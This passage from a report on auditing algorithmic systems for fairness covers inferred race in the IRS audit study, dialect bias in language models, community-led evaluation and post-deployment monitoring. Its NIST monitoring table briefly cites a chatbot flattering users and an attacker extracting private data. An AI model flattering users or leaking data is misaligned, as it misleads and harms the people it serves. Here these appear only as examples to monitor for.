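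Combining all adults gives stronger evidence of a smaller gap. Precision was 53.1% for men (420 alerts) and 44.0% for women (398 alerts), with a *p*-value of about 0.009 for the difference.

Even if the gap in precision is real, the model may work as well for women as for men. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 14.0% of the men died and 5.5% of the women. When deaths are rarer, a larger share of alerts will be false even if the model is equally good at predicting who will die. If it had detected deaths and raised false alarms at the same rates for young women as for young men, its precision for the women would have been about 43%, so the lower death rate accounts for most of the gap. Some alerts counted as false may also have been correct, with the patient surviving because staff responded to the alert.

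Eticas concluded that the tool underestimates risk for young women and, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, recommended warning hospitals about this. The precision figures suggest that the tool overestimates their risk, since it predicted 28 deaths among these women and 12 occurred. The argument for underestimation is based on missed deaths, but the disparity ratio of 1.43 compares young women with men aged 60 and over and depends on one missed death among 12. The 95% confidence interval for the share of young women's deaths that the tool misses is 0.2% to 38%.

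Missed deaths still deserve the closest attention because they are the most serious error such a tool can make. Roy and colleagues also prioritise missed cases when auditing early warnings of sepsis. If the true miss rates were 8.3% for young women and 5.0% for young men, an auditor would need roughly 900 deaths in each group to have 80% power to detect the difference. This hospital would take about 75 years to record that many deaths among young women. If all 40 hospitals and clinical centres that used the system had similar numbers, together they would record enough deaths in about two years. But each hospital sets its own alert threshold, so auditors would have to compare men and women within each hospital before combining the results.

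## How are disparities measured when group membership is unrecorded?

The employer in the previous section had recorded every applicant's group. Many operators have no such record, so an auditor must estimate who belongs to which group before comparing outcomes.

### Why the data are missing

Group membership sometimes goes unrecorded because the law forbids asking about it. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, yet they must not discriminate by race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes one exception, which lets a lender invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if it uses the answers only to check its compliance.

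Data on group membership can also be missing because of cost or distrust. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US health plans lack race data on most members, partly because people fear discrimination if they answer. In the pymetrics hiring audit, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues explain that employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it.

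Even complete records can fail to identify a community if it has no official category. The 2010 US census counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, so an auditor who uses its categories cannot find a disparity that affects Arab Americans.

### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A model can discriminate by ethnicity even when ethnicity is not one of its inputs, because other variables can carry the same information, as in the child-welfare model that excluded indigenous status. Operators often argue the opposite, that leaving ethnicity out makes such discrimination impossible.

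Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, without knowing anyone's group. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in the north, the lender approves 68% of group A and 52% of group B. Deleting group membership from the lender's files would leave this 16-percentage-point gap in place and prevent anyone from calculating it.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring the attribute can even harm everyone when the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose people who move house often have an 80% chance of repaying a loan in group A and a 20% chance in group B, and the figures are reversed for people who rarely move. If the groups are the same size, a lender that ignores group membership estimates a 50% chance for everyone. If it requires 60%, it lends to nobody. Both groups lose loans that many members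 would have repaid, and the lender loses business.

Laws against discrimination may forbid a lender to use ethnicity in its decisions. The lender can comply by keeping ethnicity in a separate file, available to auditors but not to the model.

### Inferring a group from a name and address

The usual substitute for a record is inferred group membership, an estimate based on data such as surname and neighbourhood. In the United States, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a person with surname *s* and neighbourhood *g* is Black (*B*):

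P(*B* | *s*, *g*) = P(*s*, *g* | *B*) × P(*B*) / P(*s*, *g*)

The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, so P(*s*, *g* | *B*) = P(*s* | *B*) × P(*g* | *B*). Dividing by the same expression for people who are not Black (*N*) removes P(*s*, *g*) and leaves the odds:

P(*B* | *s*, *g*) / P(*N* | *s*, *g*) = [P(*B*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*s* | *B*) / P(*s* | *N*)] × [P(*g* | *B*) / P(*g* | *N*)]

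Denise Carter, an invented person, lives in a country where 12% of people are Black, so the odds that she is Black start at 12 to 88. Each further fact about her, such as her first name, multiplies those odds by how many times as common it is among Black people as among others.

| Fact | How many times as common among Black people | Probability that she is Black |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 12% |
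| Surname Carter | 3 | 29% |
| Her neighbourhood | 2 | 45% |
| First name Denise | 2 | 62% |

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used all three facts to study US taxpayers. Their average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2%, which matched the Black share of the population. But only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more, because the method rarely gives such a high probability unless someone has distinctively Black names and lives in an overwhelmingly Black neighbourhood.

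It follows from the formula that the method is most likely to misjudge people whose names or addresses are unusual for their group:

- Black people with common names in mostly white neighbourhoods
- White people in mostly Black neighbourhoods
- People whose surname comes from a spouse or adoptive parents
- People who have recently moved to a neighbourhood where most residents belong to another group

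The categories also introduce errors. Elzayn and colleagues had to count people who identified as multiracial, or as both Black and Hispanic, as non-Black because their name data was coded that way. They also found signs that the method underestimates the probability that people who claim a tax credit for low earners are Black.

### How the errors distort a disparity

An auditor can use estimated probabilities of group membership to measure a disparity in two ways. Thresholding assigns each person to one group, for instance by counting everyone with a probability above 50% of being Black as Black. Weighting splits each person between groups, so someone with a 62% probability of being Black counts as 0.62 of a Black person and 0.38 of a non-Black person.

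Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a town that has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, each with 100 loan applicants. The advantaged group makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of those in the poor one. The auditor knows only where the applicants live. The first two policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the last reverses the second. The gaps are in percentage points.

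| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favour the disadvantaged group by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favour the advantaged group by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Under the first policy, thresholding labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged, so it counts 30 approvals under the wrong group. Thresholding tends to overstate a disparity when people do worse in places where the disadvantaged group is concentrated, a pattern that segregation by income often produces. It can understate a disparity when the pattern is reversed.

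Weighting is accurate if people with the same name and address do equally well on average, whatever their group. It understates the disparity if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours, and overstates it if that group does better. Weighting can therefore miss part of the harm when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their group, which may be the discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

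Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. When they inferred race from location alone, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. A lower threshold gave more accurate estimates only because two errors happened to offset each other.

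These errors can affect court cases and settlements. Kallus and colleagues note that US regulators used inferred race to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which the bank settled for $98 million.

### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues prove that researchers generally cannot determine a disparity by combining a dataset of decisions with a dataset of group membership if only names and addresses connect the two. They call any single figure "fundamentally spurious" and propose reporting every value consistent with the data.

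Under the second lending policy above, for example, the lender approves 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of the 100 in the poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 advantaged applicants and 30 disadvantaged ones, so the disadvantaged group must have received between 3 and 30 of the approvals there. In the poor neighbourhood, it could have received anywhere from none to all 27. In total, between 3 and 57 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants were approved, along with between 97 and 43 of the 100 advantaged applicants. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from 94 percentage points against the disadvantaged group to 14 points in its favour.

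Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, the same approvals would put the gap between 36 and 56 points, enough to establish its direction. Assumptions also narrow it, but the auditor has to defend them.

Wide bounds are less useful to a regulator than a single number, and an operator may cite them as proof that nobody has found discrimination. They are still better than a precise figure that is wrong by an unknown amount, especially when the auditor can narrow them with more evidence.

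### Race and US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues faced this problem when they studied the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which does not record taxpayers' race. An executive order from President Biden told agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity, which led the Treasury to work with Stanford researchers, according to Stanford HAI. The researchers studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, in which the IRS checks whether a return is correct.

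Bounds that allowed every possibility could not even show which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn and colleagues therefore combined weighting with a linear estimate, which fits a straight line to audit rates as the estimated probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audits a taxpayer, *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, *b* be the estimated probability and *D* the true gap. With enough data and accurate probabilities,

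weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

linear estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both average covariances are positive. This requires that, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often, and that, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

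To test these conditions, Treasury economists matched tax records to North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race. They found about 2.5 million unique matches, and both conditions held for taxpayers overall.

| Taxpayers | Share audited | Estimated Black–non-Black gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 to 1.34 |
| Claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.44% | 1.95 to 2.89 |
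| Did not claim it | 0.31% | 0.10 to 0.18 |

Overall, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers, is less reliable because the researchers could not confirm both conditions for them. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar, as were tests of the conditions in six other states.

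The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often, even among credit claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax, although it did not choose people by race.

To investigate the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoided the problem of selective labels. They simulated selection rules with different objectives. Selecting for overclaimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants, while selecting for the largest total of underreported tax led to fewer audits of them than of others.

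The largest amounts of underreported tax came from claimants who hid business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which directly affects the credit. Choosing audits to find overclaimed credits rather than underreported tax therefore explains much of the gap, but the disparity was larger than differences in overclaiming would imply. Targeting underreported tax would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

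Missing data may also have contributed. According to the IRS, records linking children to their parents often lacked the parents' Social Security numbers, particularly for Black and Hispanic fathers, which made their claims harder for the IRS to confirm. This explanation appears in TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax.

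### What the IRS did next

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised far fewer postal audits of certain tax credits, a change in how the risk score used information about where children live, and two pilots of new selection methods. He also said in *Prepared Remarks* that the agency would use inferred race only to analyse past audits, never to choose whom to audit.

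TIGTA found that the IRS had greatly reduced audits of credit claimants and introduced a new scoring model. One pilot, which looked for false business expenses, began in August 2024. But as of May 2025, the IRS had no results on whether the disparity had narrowed and no measurable goals for reducing it. It had done a preliminary analysis of the new model but thought it was too early to report the findings before most audits had closed. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

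Reducing the number of audits helps the people who avoid one but does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rate for both Black taxpayers and other taxpayers, the gap in percentage points would also halve, but Black taxpayers would still be about three to five times as likely to be audited.

### Better ways to learn who belongs to a group

A voluntary survey lets people report their own group membership, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 minority applicants. If 60% of the selected applicants answer a later survey and only 30% of the rejected ones do, the auditor will count 300 selections among 450 replies, a selection rate of 67% instead of the true 50%. Asking before the decision reduces this problem, although applicants may then worry that their answers will affect the result.

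A trusted third party can instead match the operator's records to group data held elsewhere. In the tax study, Treasury economists did this, handling the identifiable records in a separate, restricted environment and giving the other researchers anonymised results. Matching avoids a new survey, but only 47% of the records in that study had a unique match. People who move often or change their names may be harder to match, and everyone has to trust the organisation that sees both sets of records.

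Encrypted linkage reduces the need for that trust. One technique splits each person's group code into two random-looking parts and gives them to separate computers. If 1 means someone belongs to a group, the parts might be 7 and −6, and neither part alone reveals the answer. Each computer adds up its parts for everyone the tool selected, and adding the two totals gives the number of group members selected. Real systems use much larger numbers and must also match people without exposing their names.

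Encryption cannot correct an inaccurate record or supply a missing one. The totals can also expose individuals when a group is very small. If an employer has one Sámi applicant and the total shows that it selected no Sámi applicants, anyone who knows that person applied can infer that they were rejected.

For most large operators, the best starting point seems to be a voluntary question about group membership, asked before the decision, with the answers stored separately. Operators could then use links to official records to check whether people who decline to answer fare differently.

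### What EU law allows

EU privacy law prohibits processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this rule also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, so inferring ethnicity from surnames probably needs an exception too.

The AI Act originally had an exception letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

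The processing must be strictly necessary, and the operator must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- limit re-use of the data and protect people's privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing the data
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
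- record why it needed the data

In January 2026, while lawmakers were considering the change, the EU's data protection authorities asked them to keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary, according to The National Law Review.

Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. A benefits office, for example, could lawfully choose not to test whether its fraud tool flags one ethnic group too often. The ban on access by other parties protects claimants' privacy, but it also seems to prevent the office from giving the data to an outside auditor under this article, which leaves any testing to the office itself.

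### Objections to being counted

People may refuse to disclose their group membership because governments have used records of it against them. Dutch population registers recorded religion, and the German occupiers used them in the Second World War to find Jews for deportation. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army force them into camps. Those counts contained no names, so encryption that revealed only totals would not have prevented this harm.

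Another objection to inference is that it takes away people's choice not to disclose their group. Someone who leaves the ethnicity question blank may not know that an auditor will estimate the answer from their name. Werfel promised that the IRS would use the estimates only for past audits, but a later commissioner could change the policy.

Many indigenous peoples claim a right to govern data about themselves collectively. In Canada, First Nations developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles, published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

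Individual consent does not satisfy these claims, because findings about some members of a group can affect the whole group. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists at Arizona State University also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and in 2010 the university settled with the tribe and returned the samples. On this view, indigenous communities should help decide whether a child-welfare agency may record indigenous status, who may analyse it and how to interpret a higher risk score.

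Advocates of counting reply that unmeasured harm is unlikely to be remedied, and the tax case is good evidence for this. People had long suspected that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often, and TIGTA reported in 2021 that audits of credit claimants were disproportionately common in five southern states. But the IRS did not publicly acknowledge a racial disparity until 2023, after the first version of the Stanford study had estimated its size. The study was probably not the only cause of the changes that followed, since the IRS had developed its new risk score between 2020 and 2022.

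This reply supports measuring disparities, but not necessarily keeping a permanent register of everyone's ethnicity. An independent body could collect the data for a sample of people, calculate the disparities and then delete the individual records. Very small communities would gain less from this, because a sample might include too few of their members to reveal a disparity. They would also have more reason to fear being identified.

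Before agreeing to take part, a community can also reasonably ask what the operator will do with the result. TIGTA found that the IRS planned to estimate the racial makeup of the people it audited but had not decided how to use the estimates to reduce the disparity. An operator could instead commit in advance to a maximum disparity and to a remedy if the disparity exceeds it.

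## Which harms are missing from the system's records?

An auditor cannot learn from a system's records about people who are not in them, even if the auditor knows the ethnicity of everyone who is. Some people give up or never apply, some are missing from the registries the system draws on, and some are harmed without ever using it. Demeaning answers may go unreported, and other effects are too gradual or widely shared to appear in any one person's file.

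### People who never reach the system

Suppose a benefits office replaces its paper form with an online assistant. Two communities each contain 1,000 people who qualify for help.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who qualify | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complete an application | 900 | 600 |
| Receive the benefit | 810 | 540 |
| Approval rate among applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Share of qualifying people who receive the benefit | 81% | 54% |

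An audit of the applications would find an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio is 0.67 when measured against everyone who qualifies. Some of the 400 missing people in community B may have started an application and given up. The office can see these attempts if it logs unfinished forms. Others never started, perhaps because a neighbour had told them that the assistant didn't understand her. To estimate how many people are missing, the office needs outside data on how many qualify, such as a household survey. It also needs application figures from before the change, because people in community B may always have applied less often.

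Registries leave people out too. India's rural employment guarantee pays wages through Aadhaar, the national identity number. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how the research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of these payments and documented delays and rejections by caste. Such an analysis can identify failed payments but not workers who never managed to register, because they have no payment records.

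Evaluators can estimate how many people a registry misses by comparing it with a second list. Suppose a registry contains 300 children in a remote district, and a clinic has a list of 200, of whom 100 are also in the registry. If the registry includes the same share of the clinic's children as of other children, it contains about half of the district's children, so the true total is about 600 and the registry misses about 300. The estimate will be too low if the same families avoid both the clinic and the registry, which is likely where people fear the authorities.

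### Harms that nobody reports

People who have never used a system have no account and no button for complaints. The Buenos Aires police wrongly used facial recognition to search for thousands of people, who had no obvious way of knowing. A chatbot's logs also contain nothing about the people who live near its servers. *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers* (Sos, 2026) reports that residents of San José, California, objected to such centres in August 2026, while the city was drawing up guidelines for them.

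Demeaning content may also go unrecorded. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models and found that they portrayed African Americans in stereotyped ways but in extremely positive language. A filter that searches for hostile words would probably miss these portrayals, and readers who find them patronising may close the window without reporting them.

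Slow effects are even harder to report, because no single event seems worth a complaint. When a writing assistant replaces a phrase of a user's dialect with standard English, the user can change it back. But repeated for millions of people over several years, such edits could alter how a community writes, and no individual record would show the change.

### How models treat speakers of minority dialects

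Researchers can test for some of these unreported harms directly. They have studied African American English most closely. It has more than 30 million speakers and its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked the models to describe the writers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were more likely to attach negative traits such as "lazy" to writers who used African American English. When the prompt mentioned race explicitly, the same models described African Americans more positively. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was sharpest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A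 developer who tested only explicit mentions of race would have found little evidence of the bias.

Kondapally and colleagues repeated the experiment with three later models and 2,019 pairs of tweets, each consisting of an original in African American English and a standard version with the same meaning. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's *d*:

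*d* = average difference within pairs / standard deviation of those differences

If the standard versions score 0.6 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, *d* is 0.6. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

When the models rated each tweet alone, the gap in "articulation" ratings favoured standard English, with *d* between about 0.59 and 0.69. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, and DeepSeek-V3's average *d* rose by 52%. An employer that asks a model to rank applicants is closer to the second set-up. But the increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the three model families. The annotators who wrote the standard versions may also have made them more formal, which would explain part of the gap.

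The newer results on explicit labels conflict with those of the 2024 study. When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialects in the side-by-side test, two of the three models showed larger gaps. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found a similar pattern with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and also showed this bias in its decisions. Naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did.

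Models may also rewrite dialect as standard English without comment. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models on 17,479 tweets and their translations into standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

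The six models also labelled each version of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, they gave the two versions different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Poor translation could cause some of this, so the researchers translated each standard version back into the dialect. They then looked only at tweets whose label stayed the same after this step and whose back-translation native speakers considered natural. Gemma 3 gave both versions the same label in 86.6% of these pairs, compared with 84.9% of all pairs, so translation errors explain little of its inconsistency.

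*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews between African American speakers who knew each other well. The models were asked to detect five grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "she fun". Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, had an average detection rate of 98% and a precision of 85%. But when asked to continue the conversations, every model used less of the dialect than the speakers had, and the model that detected the features best used the least.

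Whether that is a harm depends on what speakers want, so counting grammatical features cannot show which response is better. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower as the chatbots used more of the dialect. In another, by Basoah and colleagues, African American users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise their dialect and when the tools imitated it.

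There is less evidence on low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A tester can translate an English test by machine, but this may understate how much worse a model performs in those languages. De Timmerman and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues used fixed rules to convert reasoning questions into African American English, models' scores fell considerably less than when people rewrote the questions. A machine-translated Somali test could likewise differ from what a Somali speaker would type. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, so speakers of many low-resource languages have no local results to consult.

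### How community-led evaluation works

Community-led evaluation starts by asking people who may be affected by a system what to look for. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which the research institute Data & Society developed over 18 months of trials, sets out one version for city staff.

1. Staff list the groups likely to feel the effects and contact organisations that work with them.
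2. Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI.
3. At a second session, staff briefly present the system, and participants discuss their hopes and concerns for an hour.
4. Staff analyse what participants told them, publish a report and take it back to the groups.

The toolkit includes consent forms and recommends interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the organisations. Without payment, people who cannot afford an unpaid evening will stay away. Payment also makes the exchange fairer. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships with community organisations, notes that technology teams gain research problems, access to data and a claim to social impact.

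Group sessions do not suit every subject. A woman who stopped claiming a benefit because she feared deportation may say so only in a private interview. A good interviewer asks about a particular event, including what she typed, what appeared on the screen and what she did next, and can then compare her account with letters, screenshots or the system's log. Local experts, such as interpreters and caseworkers, can explain why a phrase that looks harmless in translation is an insult.

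Analysts then code the transcripts, which means labelling passages with themes such as "fear of punishment" or "could not correct an error". Two analysts usually work separately and compare results. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 passages, and each applies a given label to 20. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of passages (0.2² + 0.8²). Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed it:

*κ* = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

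The value measures how consistently the analysts read the transcripts, so a low one suggests that the label is too vague. The witnesses could still be mistaken even if the value is high.

A well-documented case can show that a harm exists and how it happens, but not how common it is. If 3 of 20 interviewees gave up their claims because the assistant misread their answers, that doesn't mean 15% of all claimants did, especially if the office found the interviewees through a charity that helps people with rejected claims. Data & Society likewise states that its process "does not quantify the changes introduced by a system". But the office can use the interviews to decide what to ask in a survey of randomly chosen people, which can estimate how common the harm is.

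Sessions held before launch can suggest more harms to look for, although participants' expectations are weaker evidence than testimony about what has happened. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports on three pilots, in San José, South Africa and San Francisco. Participants, who needed no technical expertise, warned of two risks that a test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed: a tool connected with gender-based violence could retraumatise survivors, and people could come to depend on a wellness chatbot.

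### San José's street cameras

In July 2023 San José's council told staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise objects such as potholes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Young and Kneese (2025) describe the pilot from the assessors' perspective in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. The city's privacy office was already working with their team at Data & Society to gather residents' views before any wider use.

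Many residents feared that the city would use the detections to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether the system was meant for enforcement, public safety or support. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which improving the software would not address.

City officials were more hopeful, and expected the pilot to help connect homeless people with services and shelter, according to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* The same detection could serve either purpose. The April 2024 version of the pilot's rules, in the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, forbids using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, but lets the police request stored footage. The list of authorised uses includes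 parking violations and abandoned vehicles but does not mention tents or lived-in vehicles.

While the assessment was under way in 2024, *The Guardian* published a front-page article by Todd Feathers about the pilot. The article raised many of the concerns residents had already expressed, and drew a fierce public response. The city then said it would reassess the project, and moved the project's goals away from encampments and lived-in vehicles and towards road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

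Young and Kneese say the article did more than their own assessment to influence the city, which is believable because it does not flatter them. The article and the assessment probably worked in combination. Press coverage made the original plan hard to defend, and the assessment had given the city an alternative that residents wanted. City staff told the assessors that publishing the assessment earlier could have addressed some of the concerns raised in the article.

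It is less clear how far the change went. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still describes the cameras as using AI "trained to spot parking violations, illegal dumping, potholes, and lived-in vehicles". This may describe the pilot as it began in 2023. If it describes the software in September 2025, it conflicts with the assessors' account. A dated list of what the software was trained to detect would resolve this. The 97% accuracy in the title is for potholes and has no bearing on what residents feared.

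### Incident reports and missing denominators

After launch, evaluators also learn about harm from incident reports. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases, largely from news coverage, so that developers and researchers can see what has gone wrong before. These collections are more likely to include events that are sudden, easy to describe and interesting to journalists.

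Mandatory reporting depends less on the press. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include severe harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. But the duty to report arises once the provider has found a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the provider may never learn of a claimant who quietly gives up.

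San José's cameras offer a rare chance to compare residents' reports with a separate count. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* cites city figures showing that the software found 50% more street hazards, excluding potholes, than residents reported. If all those detections were correct, residents had reported at most two-thirds of these hazards. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, by a fellow working in the city's government, explains that a report depends on somebody noticing a problem, knowing how to report it and taking the time to do so.

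Unequal reporting can reverse a comparison between communities, as these invented figures for a chatbot show.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Users harmed | 100 | 60 |
| Harmed users who report it | 40% | 5% |
| Reports | 40 | 3 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 4 | 1.5 |
| Users harmed per 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

Community B suffers harm at three times the rate of community A, but its rate of reports is less than half as high. The rate of reports is the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harmed people who report it. People harmed in community A are eight times as likely to report it, which more than offsets the threefold difference in harm. A regulator that sent inspectors where reports were most frequent would send them to community A, although harm is more common in community B.

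A count with no denominator is even less informative. If reports from community A doubled to 80 while its users increased from 10,000 to 40,000, the number of reports per user would have halved. The right denominator depends on the question. For a chatbot it might be users or conversations, but for street cameras it would have to include people who sleep in vehicles along the route and are not in any customer database.

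The operator could survey 1,000 randomly chosen users from each community and ask whether the chatbot had harmed them and whether they had reported it. If all of them answered fully and honestly, it would expect to find about 10 harmed users in community A and 30 in community B, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Reports would still be useful for discovering new kinds of harm that the survey might not cover.

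### Do participants represent their community?

Critics of community-led evaluation object that the participants are not a random sample. They have spare time, connections to an organisation and often strong views, and the organisation may have its own priorities.

San José's experience partly supports this objection. Young and Kneese write that the concerns in their assessment came primarily from people working for immigrant rights, while the city directly contacted organisations representing homeless people. For the next phase, the city held webinars aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs and ran an information table at a car-free street festival. Arias, of the non-profit US Ignite, reports that survey respondents were comfortable with the technology if humans oversaw it, and that the project team then put more emphasis on bike lanes. People living in vehicles might have answered the survey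 differently.

Defenders can rightly reply that a witness need not be representative to show that a harm exists. If one worker's wages failed to arrive because two databases spelled her name differently, the system can cause that harm, whether or not she represents other workers. But a claim about what a community wants, such as "Residents want the cameras to watch bike lanes", is about how many people hold a view, so it needs a representative survey.

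The officials and engineers who would otherwise decide alone are usually even less representative than the people who attend a meeting. This is a good reason to hear from more people, but not to treat one meeting as a vote. Evaluators can recruit through several organisations that are likely to disagree, record who declined to take part, and report minority views separately instead of averaging them with the rest. In a community of 40 households, they can try to speak to every household, which removes most of the concern about representativeness and even allows them to count responses, provided that the published report does not make individual families easy to recognise.

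## How is a general-purpose assistant evaluated in use?

A hiring tool or a fraud model has one main job, so an auditor can count what happened after each of its decisions. People use an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for thousands of purposes. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on its chat service, Claude.ai. The ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations, falling to 19% by February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

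A general-purpose assistant has so many uses that evaluators learn little about any one of them from an average. Suppose questions about welfare benefits make up 0.5% of an assistant's conversations, and an update cuts the share it answers correctly from 95% to 75%. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

The uses of a general-purpose assistant have no outcome in common. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't find out whether a user stopped taking a medicine or won an interview after a conversation, because the log ends when the user closes the window. Evaluators therefore need several kinds of evidence, including conversation logs, surveys and experiments.

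### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Question | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Its medical answers get worse |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Replies stop at busy times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | It flatters users |
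| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A stranger extracts private data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | It keeps children's data illegally |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Millions of people start to write alike |

NIST's category of large-scale impacts comes closest to covering effects on society, but NIST defines it as measuring "system properties that have wide downstream impacts" rather than the impacts themselves. The report also excludes societal indicators and broad economic trends from its scope.

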